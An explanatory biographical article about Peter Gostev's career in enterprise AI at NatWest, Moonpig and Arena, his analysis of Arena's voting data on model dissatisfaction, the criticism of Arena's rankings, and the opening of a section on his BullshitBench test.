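# Peter Gostev: career in enterprise AI and public work on measuring language models

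## His career as biographical notices record it

Peter Gostev is AI Capability Lead at Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes. He also created BullshitBench, an open-source test of whether a model detects nonsensical questions. Before Arena, he spent about two years as Head of AI at Moonpig, a British online greeting-card retailer, and before that he worked on AI strategy at the bank NatWest. He started out in strategy and analytics, partly at the consulting firm Accenture.

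Most of his public work concerns large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on a large amount of text, first to predict how a passage continues and then to answer written requests. Gostev's job at NatWest and Moonpig was to find uses for the models within each company, and he now evaluates how good they are at Arena.

| Period | Employer | Post |
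|---|---|---|
| Dates unknown | Accenture, and possibly others | Strategy and analytics; exact title unknown |
| Dates unknown, probably until late 2023 | NatWest Group | AI Strategy Lead |
| From about the turn of 2024 until some time between October 2025 and March 2026 | Moonpig | Head of AI (in one place, "Director of Data") |
| From March 2026 at the latest | Arena | AI Capability Lead |

The fullest account of Gostev's career is *Peter Gostev*, a speaker page by AI Engineer, which organised a 2026 conference where he gave a talk. The page lists all four of his employers in order but gives no dates. Everything else comes from podcast notes and conference programmes, which usually cover one or two jobs each.

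Biographical notices are decent evidence that someone held a post, since a wrong employer would embarrass both the speaker and the organiser, and several organisers agree on where Gostev worked. They are poor evidence of how well the person did the job, because organisers write them to attract an audience. For example, the notes for *The strategy and use cases used by a company to implement AI*, an episode of the business podcast Leveraging AI, promise listeners the means to "replicate Moonpig's AI-driven success in your own company". In the recording, however, Gostev told the host, Isar Meitis, that Moonpig had not yet reached any maturity in its use of language models, and that he would not claim to have solved the problem of training colleagues to use them.

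The agreement between the notices is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Gostev is probably the source, directly or indirectly, for most of what organisers have written about him. AI Engineer's paragraph on Moonpig mentions customer service, the tagging of greeting cards, and a mix of quick improvements and longer experiments, all of which Gostev had described to Meitis in 2024.

### Accenture and NatWest

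According to AI Engineer, Gostev "began his career in strategy and analytics, including at Accenture", a multinational firm that sells consulting and technology services to large organisations. The word "including" suggests that he had other employers in those years. "Strategy and analytics" could cover work as different as advising a client's executives and building sales forecasts, and no notice gives more detail.

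AI Accelerator Institute's *The bullsh*t benchmark*, the programme entry for a talk he gave in May 2026, lists his experience in "fintech, consumer, and enterprise settings". Fintech, short for financial technology, usually means companies that sell financial services through software, so the entry may refer to another early job. The word may also be a loose reference to NatWest, the only financial employer anyone names.

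None of the notices or interviews gives his education, or the dates of his time at Accenture and NatWest.

IBM describes NatWest Group as a major retail and commercial bank in the United Kingdom. The bank has about 60,000 employees, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School, which has worked with it on language models. Only the AI Accelerator Institute's entry gives Gostev's exact title there, "AI Strategy Lead". AI Engineer describes him as "leading AI strategy at NatWest Group". *Driving AI Evolution Across Enterprises and Startups*, an undated podcast page from Encord, which makes data tools for AI developers, credits him with "leading AI initiatives" at the bank.

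Someone who leads a bank's AI strategy decides, or at least proposes, what the whole bank does with AI. An "AI Strategy Lead" at a bank of that size might do that, or might be one of several people with similar titles in a strategy team. No notice mentions whom Gostev reported to or how many people worked for him, so repeating his title is safer than saying he led the bank's AI strategy.

Gostev implemented language models at both NatWest and Moonpig, according to the notes to High Agency's podcast episode *How to Create AI Strategy in Enterprises with Peter Gostev from Moonpig* (16 October 2024). Few large companies had language-model projects of any size before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Gostev was at Moonpig by about the start of 2024. His language-model work at NatWest therefore most likely dates from 2023, though he could have joined the bank years earlier.

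No biographical notice connects Gostev with Cora, NatWest's well-used customer chatbot. The bank launched Cora in 2017 and, according to IBM, set out to add generative AI to it in 2024, when Gostev had probably already left.

### Moonpig

Moonpig sells personalised cards and gifts online. It has to make and deliver physical products, so it has stock, shipping and a customer-service department as well as a website. Meitis introduced it on his podcast as a publicly traded company, and the podcast notes list 500 staff, less than a hundredth of NatWest's number. In that interview, Gostev contrasted Moonpig with the larger organisations where he had worked before. He said innovation inside their existing teams was so hard that such companies often moved it elsewhere, and then could not deliver anything.

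His starting date comes from the same conversation, which Leveraging AI published on 1 October 2024. Gostev said he had joined "about nine months ago". Meitis had recorded the episode live some days earlier. Gostev referred to o1-preview, released on 12 September, as OpenAI's latest model. Meitis, who was in Florida, mentioned a hurricane that was still some way off, which fits Hurricane Helene, which reached the Florida coast on 26 September. Nine months before late September is late December 2023, but Gostev was estimating, so his start can only be dated to within a month or two of the new year.

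(The o1-preview model was the first widely available reasoning model, a kind of language model that developers train to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. The extra steps help most with mathematics, programming and other problems where one mistake early on spoils the result. They also take more time and computing power.)

A conference programme supports the estimate. AI & Data Analytics Network's *Peter Gostev* lists him as "Head of AI Moonpig" on a panel about generative AI strategy on "Tuesday 21st May". The page gives no year, but 21 May fell on a Tuesday in 2024 and will not again until 2030. He was therefore in the post by that spring, and this is the earliest notice of it found.

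Sources differ on Gostev's title at Moonpig. The notes to the Leveraging AI episode list him as "Director of Data at Moonpig", but in the episode Meitis introduces him as head of AI, and Gostev does not correct him. A change of job within the company is unlikely to explain the difference, because he would have had to go from Head of AI to Director of Data and back again. He was already listed as Head of AI in the programme for May 2024, months before the notes with the other title. Raza Habib of Humanloop, the software company behind the High Agency podcast, also called him head of AI in a write-up of the episode recorded that October. Encord uses the same title, as do later notices that mention his time at Moonpig.

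His description of the job also fits "Head of AI" better than "Director of Data". He told Meitis that he ran a fairly small central team, mostly engineers, which tried out generative AI and then helped other departments build things with it. That is a narrower job than running a company's data. "Director of Data" is most likely a slip by whoever wrote the notes, though it might have been a formal grade that he did not use in public. Either way, "Head of AI" is the title to use.

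Two technical terms come up often when he talks about this job. The first is API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model and get answers back without anyone typing into a chat window. For example, a retailer can write a short program that sends ten thousand product descriptions to a model one after another and stores tags for each. The company usually pays by the amount of text sent and received. It needs someone who can program, but it does not have to train its own model. Gostev thought that most of the opportunity for a company like Moonpig lay in this simple kind of use.

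A custom GPT is easier to make because it requires no programming. It is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one task by writing instructions and attaching documents, such as a company's guide to tone or its returns policy. Colleagues can then chat with it as they would with ordinary ChatGPT. Anthropic's projects and Google's Gems are close equivalents. A custom GPT needs somebody there to use it, so it suits a person drafting one reply better than a system that must process every order overnight.

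Gostev stayed at Moonpig until at least October 2025. In *Agentic AI, Sora & GPT-5*, an episode of the podcast The AI Lyceum, Samraj Matharu described him as the company's Head of AI, in charge of generative AI across the whole business. The episode page is undated, but it was online by 18 December 2025, and the discussion includes an inside account of DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, which took place that year on 6 October. Press reports from March 2026 place Gostev at Arena, so he changed jobs within about five months of the conference. If he started at Moonpig at the turn of 2024, he was there for between 21 and 26 months.

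### Arena

Arena runs a website where anyone can send a request to two anonymous AI models at once. The user reads both answers and votes for one before the site reveals the models' names. The company ranks the models using a large number of these votes.

The project began in 2023 as research at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Its founders include Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, whom the technology news site TechCrunch interviewed for *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026). TechCrunch reported that the company went from a doctoral research project to a valuation of $1.7 billion in seven months, and that its rankings had come to influence funding and the launch of new models. According to a news item on Arena's own site, its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million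 eight months after the company launched its commercial service.

At Moonpig, Gostev was a customer of the companies that make language models. His position is now very different, because he works for Arena, a firm that judges those models and does business around that judging. Gostev (2026) mentioned in a talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, that Arena carries out private evaluations as well as public ones. When the founders turned the project into a company, they wrote that staying neutral would "always be essential to the success of our business", and Arena has an obvious commercial reason to protect its reputation for fairness. Still, anyone reading Gostev's charts should know that his employer has a stake in the subject he comments on.

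Benchmarks are a more common way to compare models than Arena's ranking. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model faces the same questions, so the scores are easy to compare, and anyone with the questions and the scoring rule can repeat the test. But once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and if the questions leak into training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Arena partly avoids these problems because its users keep bringing new requests, but this also means the test is never quite the same twice. Gostev works with both methods. He draws on Arena's votes for many of his charts, and BullshitBench is a benchmark.

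"AI Capability Lead" is not a standard industry title. The AI Accelerator Institute comes closest to defining it in its entry on him, which describes his focus as evaluating how the most advanced models and tools perform in real use. His talks since joining Arena fit that description. It is unclear from the entry whether he manages a team or has any say in how Arena calculates its rankings.

No announcement by Gostev of this or any earlier move has been found. He told Meitis in 2024 that LinkedIn was the best place to follow him, so it is the most likely source of exact dates. The notices after March 2026 are at least consistent. The AI Accelerator Institute's programme lists him at Arena on 21 May 2026, and around June he appeared on the weekly news podcast ThursdAI as "Peter Gostev from Arena", in an episode that also covered the company's new ranking of AI agents.

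## What he says he did at NatWest and Moonpig

Almost everything known about Gostev's projects at NatWest and Moonpig comes from Gostev himself, most fully from his interview with Leveraging AI in autumn 2024. He was open about which projects his team had finished, which it had only tried and which it had decided against, and that makes his account easier to believe. However, no controlled comparison or financial result for any of the projects is public.

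### NatWest

The only one of his NatWest projects on record is a tool for searching the bank's internal human-resources policies, which AI Engineer lists among the applications he "explored". The tool relied on retrieval. An employee types a question, such as how much leave a new parent gets. The software finds the passages in the policy documents that are closest to the question and sends them with the question to a language model, which writes its answer from those passages. Without retrieval, the model would have to answer from its training data, which is unlikely to include a bank's internal rules. Retrieval also means that when a policy changes, someone only has to replace the document.

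The word "explored" doesn't make clear whether any employee ever used the tool. In August 2024, NatWest Group announced in *Simplifying our colleague experience with Gen AI* that its staff chatbot, Ask Archie, had gained generative AI and could now point colleagues to specific documents and policies. This is close to what Gostev had worked on, but he had already left the bank, and no source found connects his work to the chatbot's new features.

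According to AI Engineer, he ran into security, coordination and deployment constraints at the bank. The page gives no details, but each could apply to an HR tool. Questions about sick leave or a grievance are confidential, so the bank would have to decide whether another company's model may process them. HR, legal, security and technology staff would all have to agree to the project, and someone would have to turn a working demonstration into a service for a very large workforce. The University of Edinburgh Business School adds that NatWest's systems have to comply with regulation, follow the bank's tone of voice and business rules, and avoid producing biased or illegal content. In his episode of Humanloop's *High Agency*, judging by the chapter list, Gostev spent more than six minutes on the difficulties of building with AI in a large enterprise, about twice as long as on Moonpig's use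 cases.

### A small central team at Moonpig

Gostev's larger employers had cut innovation off from the teams that did the work, and he wanted Moonpig's central team to avoid that mistake. The company had tried generative AI before he joined but had decided that a general invitation to experiment was not enough. Gostev told Leveraging AI that people lack intuition for what generative AI can and cannot do, so a company needs a few people with the time to find out.

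Gostev's team sometimes tested an idea and built the project itself. At other times, it helped a department's already good engineers use a language model to solve a problem stuck on their backlog. Either way, he thought a project had to end up with the people who would build and own it.

The second way could take very little of his time. Gostev said that in about three cases he spent only a couple of days with a team, which then built the thing on its own. The developers had not known that a language model could solve their problem, what a request to the API looks like, or how to specify the format of the answer. He said these were his favourite projects because he could do a nearly unlimited number of them. He did not say what the teams had built, so there is no way to check how much they gained.

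He preferred to hire engineers who had later learned to use AI. He thought the more popular route into such jobs was from data science or machine learning, and he had some doubts about it. Specialists in those fields are used to preparing data and training models, whereas most of the work at Moonpig was building ordinary software that sent requests to somebody else's model. He worried that they would find this dull, and he thought companies should keep giving them the hard problems they were good at.

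Meitis, the host, instead recommended a committee with members from every department, most of whom need no technical skills, because finance and marketing staff notice different problems and can each promote the tools among their own colleagues. Gostev did not dispute this. He also relied on non-engineers, but as users of ready-made tools. He admitted that he did not yet have the network of enthusiasts he wanted.

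### How he chose projects

Gostev divided the opportunities into three groups. The first was staff using ready-made tools, as when people in HR or communications set up custom GPTs for their own work. The second was projects that needed engineering but would almost certainly work. The third was exploratory work, mainly with image models, since greeting cards are a visual product, and perhaps with audio and video. The scheme seems to have lasted, because the notes to *AI Transformation at Scale*, a July 2025 episode of the alphalist podcast for technology executives, list nearly the same three groups as "tool adoption, automation workflows, experimental features".

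He expected some of the exploratory work to reach Moonpig's customers within months. According to Moonpig Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025), the company launched a feature in December 2024 that let customers turn their handwriting into a font, and added AI-generated stickers in February 2025. Customers had created more than 4 million of these stickers by the time of the report. The timing fits, but no source found for this report credits Gostev's team with either feature. Moonpig had also had a separate data science team for many years, so not everything the company did with AI while he was there can be attributed to him.

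To choose among projects, Gostev first asked whether anyone cared about the problem, which he treated as a given. Then he asked whether the project was deliverable. It had to work technically, and an idea that required combining seven sources of data would probably lose out to something easier. It also needed time from the stakeholder, meaning the manager whose department would use the result, who has to supply documentation, give feedback and help when something breaks. Gostev considered the stakeholder's time the most important test in practice, because even the best estimate of a project's value is useless if the stakeholder is busy for the next 18 months.

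Moonpig Group's official method sounds different from Gostev's. The company told shareholders that it funded the technology projects likely to add most to revenue growth or margin, and that it expected most of them to pay back within two years. Gostev did some formal ranking too, but a project that costs a few hundred pounds and takes two days hardly needs a forecast. One weakness of his rule is that a team that goes wherever it finds willing partners will tend to miss the busiest departments, which may have the most to gain from automation. Habib, who also interviewed him, reported that small teams had improved productivity and reduced costs, but that significant effects on revenue were still to come.

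His other habit was to build a prototype before holding any meeting about priorities. He would meet the stakeholder in the morning and send over a custom GPT in the afternoon, whereas a team would usually rank the idea against others and wait for a developer before building anything. He and the stakeholder could then discuss the prototype instead of guessing whether the idea would work. If he needed more control over the output, he moved to OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing models, where he could make a model return its answer in a fixed structure that other software can read. A year later, he was still telling Matharu that people overthink AI and should test small ideas quickly.

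A custom GPT prototype is only a partial test of whether a project can be delivered. It can show within an hour that a model writes acceptable replies, but not how hard it will be to connect the model to the company's order system.

### Tagging the products

Online shops tag products with words such as "birthday" or "dog" so that customers can find them by searching or filtering. Moonpig's team sent product descriptions and images to vision models, language models that also accept pictures, and used the answers to improve the tags. Gostev said the API bill was about 300, then said it was maybe 500, without giving a currency.

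Gostev did not say how many products the run covered. The group now has more than 40,000 card designs, and if the team tagged about that many, the bill was roughly a penny or a cent per design. He also left out the engineers' time, which may well have cost more than the API.

At that price, he argued, the work was worth doing even if the benefit was close to zero. He also liked that if the company decided halfway through that it wanted more or fewer tags, the team could edit the prompt and run the whole catalogue again. They could also try different approaches on different brands and compare them.

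He told Leveraging AI that Moonpig had "certainly" seen an uplift, which varied with how good the earlier tags had been. He did not say how large the uplift was, or whether he meant sales or something else. Moonpig could have measured it properly, since it runs many controlled tests every month that show different versions of a feature to different groups of customers.

This project has the best independent support of the three. Moonpig Group told shareholders in its 2025 report that it used the latest AI models to tag its cards and scan their images. Its *Strategic report* (2026) credited AI-powered tagging and recommendation models with helping customers find more relevant cards and gifts. Neither passage quantifies the effect.

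### Estimating customer satisfaction

Companies often measure satisfaction with the Net Promoter Score (NPS). Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. Few customers respond. Gostev thought that surveys covered a low single-digit percentage of Moonpig's customer-service conversations, though he did not know the exact figure.

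His idea was to have a language model read every conversation and estimate the rating the customer would have given. Coverage would rise from around 1% to 100%, and managers could see the results on a dashboard the next day. The model could also record what each conversation was about, whether the agent had handled it well and whether the customer had mentioned a fault on the website. He said that at most companies, an agent who hears about a fault has to tell a manager, who then tells the developers, and the message probably gets lost before it reaches them.

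Moonpig had not deployed this when he described it. He had done some light experimentation, in which the estimates seemed well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched the real ratings. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the only real ratings come from the few customers who answered the survey. Those customers may differ from the rest, for example by being angrier, so a model could match their ratings well and still be wrong about everybody else. The transcript also doesn't show whether the replacement card arrived.

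The obstacle he described was moving data between systems. The team would have to extract conversations from the customer-service software and load them into Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing data. A language model would then score them, either inside Snowflake or through an outside API. Finally, the results had to reach someone who could act on them. He first planned a bot that would post updates in Slack, the company's messaging system, and he hoped to give customer-service managers direct access later. Some, but not all, of the data was already flowing. He said language models had made the scoring possible for the first time, but the other steps were about as hard as before.

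By July 2025 Gostev had put a number on this point. According to the notes to *AI Transformation at Scale*, "80% of AI projects involve traditional software engineering". He more likely meant that ordinary engineering makes up about 80% of the work in a project, since the notes also describe most AI work as integration, scaffolding and deployment. The literal reading, that four projects in five need some ordinary engineering, would be unsurprising. The figure is presumably an estimate from experience, as the notes mention no time records. The satisfaction project shows how it could be true, since the prompt is perhaps a day's work and the rest is moving data around.

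### Rewriting messages and leaving refunds to people

By autumn 2024, Moonpig had more or less automated its replies to customers asking where their order was. Gostev's team then looked at how agents handled the remaining messages. Agents usually picked a template and spent a lot of time inserting the customer's name, describing the particular problem, and changing the layout to suit chat or email.

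The team built a small application that sits beside the agent's usual software. It takes in the conversation so far, applies rules for the channel and adapts the message. The agent still decides how to solve the customer's problem, and the model isn't used to decide whether to give a refund or how large it should be.

Gostev estimated that including refunds would have made the project about ten times as big. The model would need the refund policy and instructions on which facts to collect before applying it. It might have to request a photograph of a damaged gift and assess what it showed. Agents also use discretion, such as by refunding a very good customer who does not strictly qualify. All this would cover only one kind of request. Nobody carried out the larger project, so the factor of ten is a guess, but the extra tasks are specific enough to make a large multiple plausible.

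The tool had only recently gone live when he spoke to Leveraging AI. He reported very good feedback but gave no figures for time saved. He was still looking for faults by comparing the text agents received with the text they sent. Most differences were a matter of taste, such as formatting. He wanted to catch problems like missing Moonpig branding, which had come up repeatedly in testing. By default, a model would not treat branding as more important than layout, but he found o1-preview sorted the differences well.

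Meitis preferred this design to that of Klarna, the Swedish payments company, which he said had let 700 customer-service employees go because a chatbot now did their work. (Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, not that it had let 700 employees go.) Gostev replied that Moonpig had considered a similar project but lacked documentation written for a language model. His example was a small internal table showing when to give a refund, such as after a delay of more than a certain number of days. Human agents know what the table is for and what happens before and after they consult it. For a model, someone has to write all of that down and keep it up to date. Gostev thought this documentation had to be perfect, because a model cannot ask its manager.

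He did not know how Klarna did it, but supposed that it had a large operation maintaining such documents. This might make sense for a company of Klarna's size, since writing the documents takes about the same work whether the chatbot handles thousands of conversations or millions. At Moonpig, he did not want to spend eight months on them when he had so many other ideas to try.

The argument about cost is stronger than the argument that the documents must be perfect. A chatbot that can't ask a manager for help can still pass difficult cases to a human agent, so the documents only have to be good enough for the cases it handles itself.

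Moonpig has increasingly automated its customer service. Retail Gazette reported in *Moonpig sales and profits surge as it ramps up AI* that a better chatbot had cut enquiries needing a person in the year to April 2024. Most of that year was before Gostev arrived. In its next annual report, Moonpig Group wrote that chatbots were handling a greater share of queries. By the 2026 report, when he had moved to Arena, AI-enabled customer service was resolving around a third of contacts, and Moonpig Group claimed improvements in speed, cost and customer satisfaction.

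This does not show that he was wrong in 2024. Questions about late orders could make up much of that third, and the company does not disclose whether the system decides refunds. Models also improved a lot in the meantime, so a project that was too expensive in 2024 could have made sense by 2026. But anyone who cites his refund example as a reason to keep people in charge of customer service should give its date.

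### Teaching colleagues to use ChatGPT

Nearly 200 people at Moonpig, about 40% of the staff, were using ChatGPT by autumn 2024. Gostev said he had not expected so many. He had announced the tool in a single Slack message and then relied on word of mouth, because he did not want people to sign up just to follow a fashion and then never use it.

He offered optional drop-in sessions, as well as sessions for interested teams, in which they often built a custom GPT together. He also held larger sessions for whole departments. In one of these, he had the company's senior leaders build a custom GPT themselves, because he thought senior people found it hardest to make time to try what they had read about.

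Gostev's main lesson was that people have to learn by doing. Someone who uses these models every day picks up a lot without noticing, such as how much text a model can take in and which tasks it tends to get wrong. He did not believe that anyone, however talented, could learn this without trying the models, and he was still struggling to pass it on. This knowledge also mattered for choosing projects, because people who don't know what a model can do will not recognise a good use for one in their own department.

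The biggest problem was a lack of time to try things out, which was also the most common complaint when he surveyed the ChatGPT users. Even after training, people went back to their normal work and did not find the four hours they needed to finish something useful. So he sometimes sat down with a few of them for half a day until they had a working result. This helped a lot, but he could have done it 30 more times and still had ideas left. Meitis, who trains companies for a living, went further and concluded that managers should put the sessions in people's calendars and that the boss should attend.

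According to the notes to *AI Transformation at Scale*, the number of users at Moonpig had grown from 130 to more than 400 by July 2025, although nobody was required to adopt the tool. The starting figure is undated, but the nearly 200 users of autumn 2024 fall between the two. Moonpig had about 150 software engineers, according to the same notes, so at least 250 users had other jobs even if every engineer was a user.

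It is less clear how much these people used it. A "user" could work with a model all day or have opened an account and forgotten about it, and the notes do not specify which tools count. ChatGPT was also spreading quickly outside Moonpig in those months, so some of the growth would probably have happened without any training sessions.

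## His commentary and charts on model progress

Gostev also comments on AI on X and LinkedIn, mostly through charts of how language models are improving.

Gostev clearly has some readers in the industry, but it is unclear whether they number in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands. No public source on him gives a dated follower count or reproduces a chart from his years at NatWest or Moonpig. A newsletter that summarises AI discussion on X has tagged him in at least three issues. Podcast hosts have also sought him out. Matharu called him "a leading voice in practical, hype-free AI", and Encord interviewed him for a series whose earlier guests included the creator of Google Street View. But hosts tend to praise their guests, so this is weak evidence of how widely he is read.

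His charts of Arena's data are much better documented, because he explained them one by one in "What Do Models Still Suck At?", his talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference. The video came out on 24 April 2026.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Besides choosing one of the two anonymous answers, Arena's users can call a tie or mark both as bad. The company converts these votes into a score for each model. The scale comes from Elo ratings, which chess players use, and only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, the expected share of votes for A, counting a tie as half a vote, is

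$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 105 points gives about 65%.

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which the research group LMSYS announced the project that became Arena, ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes. It used the rating method used in chess, which adjusts both competitors' scores after every contest, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over the years, but a given version of a language model should stay the same. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. This made the ratings more stable and the margins of error more precise.

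By the time of his talk, Gostev had data from more than 5.5 million votes and about 700 text models. He argued that models cannot saturate this test, because one model will always be better than another. That is true only while voters can tell which answer is better. If two answers to a legal question both look competent, a voter without legal training may choose the longer or better formatted one. Arena can correct statistically for length and formatting, which it calls style control, but this does not help a voter notice a wrong citation.

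### Why he distrusts the rising lines

One chart in the talk plots the Arena score of each model developer's highest-scoring model over time, from the second quarter of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, into 2026. Each developer has a coloured line, and all the lines go up.

When a company releases a worse model, its older one usually remains its best, so its line on the chart stays flat instead of falling. The chart is therefore good evidence of how fast the best models have improved and which company was ahead when, but not of whether each new release is better than the last.

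Gostev compared it with charts from METR, a research organisation. To make them, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. He said these charts "surprise us every time no matter how prepared we are" and encourage a feeling that general intelligence is only one more release away.

He complained that a benchmark has to condense work into narrow, well-specified tasks, because anything else is hard to score. Much white-collar work depends on judgment that nobody has written down, so a model could get much better at the tasks on METR's charts without improving as much at the work around them. He did not think the charts themselves were wrong.

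The Arena score avoids part of this problem because users bring their own requests and judge the answers however they like. But it only compares models with each other. If every model gave useless tax advice, voters would still prefer the least useless, and the best model would still get a high score. Voting that both answers are bad does not change this, because Arena's published ranking code has counted such votes as ties.

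### The dissatisfaction rate

Gostev's idea was to use the votes in which people rated both answers as bad. What he called the dissatisfaction rate is the number of these votes divided by all votes in the selected battles, where a battle is one comparison between two models.

He included only battles between the top 25 models, so that two small, weak models both failing would not raise the rate. He must mean the top 25 at each date, since today's best models did not exist in 2023. The rate therefore describes what users got from the best models available at the time.

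Before reasoning models, the rate was between 17% and 20%. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and to about 9% in the latest period on the chart. Gostev found 9% surprisingly high for pairs of good models. The timing suggests that reasoning helped, but the models and their users also changed in other ways over the same months.

The 9% figure is the share of pairs in which both answers are bad, not the share of all answers that are bad. The share of all answers that are bad depends on how often two models fail on the same request. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer fails with the same probability p. If the two failures are independent, both answers fail with probability p², so a pair rate of 9% means that p is 30%. If the two models always fail together, p is 9%. The true value is probably in between, because both models tend to fail on hard requests, but they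 also make different mistakes.

This also affects how large the improvement looks. The pair rate roughly halved, from 17–20% to 9%. If failures were independent throughout, the rate for single answers would have fallen by only about a third, from 41–45% to 30%.

The rate excludes some dissatisfied users, because someone who gets two poor answers may still vote for the better one. A "both bad" vote also doesn't necessarily mean that the answers were wrong. Gostev gave the example of asking for a joke, where he thought the answer was always bad.

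The talk did not compare the models with people. If two competent professionals answered the same requests, some users would surely reject both of their answers too. The 9% therefore shows that users are often unhappy with the best models, but it doesn't measure how far those models are from a good human adviser.

### Changing requests and expectations

Gostev said people now send Arena much harder requests than they did three years ago. Their standards have probably risen too, so an answer that impressed someone in 2023 might get a "both bad" vote in 2026.

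This effect could be large. Suppose users reject both answers to 30% of hard requests and 5% of easy ones. If a fifth of requests are hard, the overall rejection rate is 10%. If the share of hard requests doubles, the rate rises to 15%, even though the models are as good as before.

If Gostev is right that requests got harder, the fall from 17–20% to 9% understates how much the models improved. A rise in one of his lines also doesn't necessarily mean that models got worse, and he explained some of the bumps this way. But this explanation could be used to excuse almost any bad result. To test it, Arena could give 2023 requests to current models and ask today's users to vote on the answers. This would control for changes in the requests, but not for changes in voters' standards.

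### Mathematics, medicine and law

The average hides large differences between subjects. At the start, users rejected both answers to 25–27% of mathematics requests. Gostev said this rate then fell a great deal but did not give the latest figure. Creative writing improved less.

He then narrowed the data to expert prompts, which Arena classifies as hard, realistic work in some field. Together with the top-25 rule, this cut nearly six million prompts to about 40,000. He charted five fields separately on the same vertical scale. For quantitative work such as mathematics and physics, dissatisfaction was very high in late 2024 and early 2025 and then dropped steeply. In medicine, finance and law, it fell only a little.

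Gostev suggested that model developers had perhaps not focused on those three fields, but added that he did not know enough about them to say more. Another likely reason is that computers can check the answers to many mathematics problems, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. This is much harder to do with legal advice.

A common scale can also make the contrast look bigger than it is. Dissatisfaction halves whether it falls from 26% to 13% or from 10% to 5%, but the second line looks much flatter because it drops by only 5 points instead of 13. He did not read out the rates for medicine, finance or law, so it is unclear from the talk how much of the difference comes from the scale.

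Small samples are another problem. If the 40,000 prompts were spread evenly over five fields and eight quarters, each data point would rest on 1,000 votes, and a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With only 200 votes, which is plausible for a smaller field like law, the margin would be about 4 percentage points, enough to hide a modest improvement or create the appearance of one.

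Gostev reported that average dissatisfaction on expert software prompts fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. One user wanted a detailed game design document, and another wanted an agent improved so that it could run every day without supervision. He also split these prompts into areas such as security, agent systems and gaming. Models did fairly well on agent systems, while their results on GPU computing went up and down, possibly because people had begun to make harder requests.

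Gaming interested him most, because the data matched his own experience. Whenever he tried to build a game with a language model, he found the mechanics incoherent and the result neither interesting nor challenging. He plays games but does not develop them, and he knew of no good benchmark for how well models build them. Games illustrate his general point well, because a program can check whether a game runs but not whether it is fun.

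Arena had already compared expert and general requests a few months earlier in *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from 1 December 2025. It names no author, and Gostev may not have joined the company by then, so the work may not be his. For each of 139 models, Arena subtracted the general score from the score on expert prompts. The median difference was +15 points for reasoning models and −9 for the others. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were 5 points apart on general requests, but Claude led by 105 points on expert ones. These results support Gostev's decision to look at expert prompts separately.

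### Criticism of Arena's rankings

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper that researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published in April 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using Arena scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

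The paper's main charge was that Arena let a few large companies test many unreleased models in private and then publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. With 27 equal variants and a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. More data helps a company learn what Arena's voters like and train its models to provide it.

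Arena replied that it published scores only for models that companies released, and that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024. If the released model's score is based on new votes, luck affects it much less. The reply does less to address the concern about training for voters' tastes. When a company picks the most popular of 27 variants, voters do prefer that model, but it may not be any better at other work.

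Arena had changed its rules earlier that month because of a related problem. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked near the top but was not the version the public could download. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version, which ranked far lower. The paper also proposed a strict limit on the number of private variants per company, but there is no evidence that Arena has adopted one.

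This criticism applies less to Gostev's dissatisfaction rate than to the ranking. The rate pools 25 models, so it matters little which company gained a few points. But if companies have learned to please Arena's voters in particular, dissatisfaction would have dropped more on Arena than elsewhere.

Arena also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI Evaluations, a service that gives model makers and other companies detailed analysis based on its users' votes. Some of its customers are therefore companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that its revenue had more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026 and that customers pay according to use. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, called the public ranking a "charity" and a loss leader, and said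 that companies could not pay to be listed or removed.

A loss leader is something a business gives away to sell something else. Arena therefore has an interest in a reputation for fairness, but also a reason not to upset the large laboratories that buy its evaluations.

Gostev's argument that benchmarks miss what users care about suits Arena, which sells users' judgments, though his results also show users rejecting the work of Arena's own customers. He said Arena had not shared this data before. In his talk, he referred listeners to the company's public datasets, but the 5,000 expert conversations Arena has released are far too few to recalculate charts based on 40,000 prompts.

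## BullshitBench, his test of whether models reject nonsense

Arena's votes show how often users reject both answers, but not what was wrong with them. BullshitBench tests for one fault, answering a nonsensical question as if it made sense.

### How the test works

Version 1 had 55 general questions. Version 2 has 100 new ones, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics, according to the project's public page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* (petergpt is Gostev's GitHub username). A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on the software questions, and a single question in law or medicine changes its score in that field by almost 7 percentage points.

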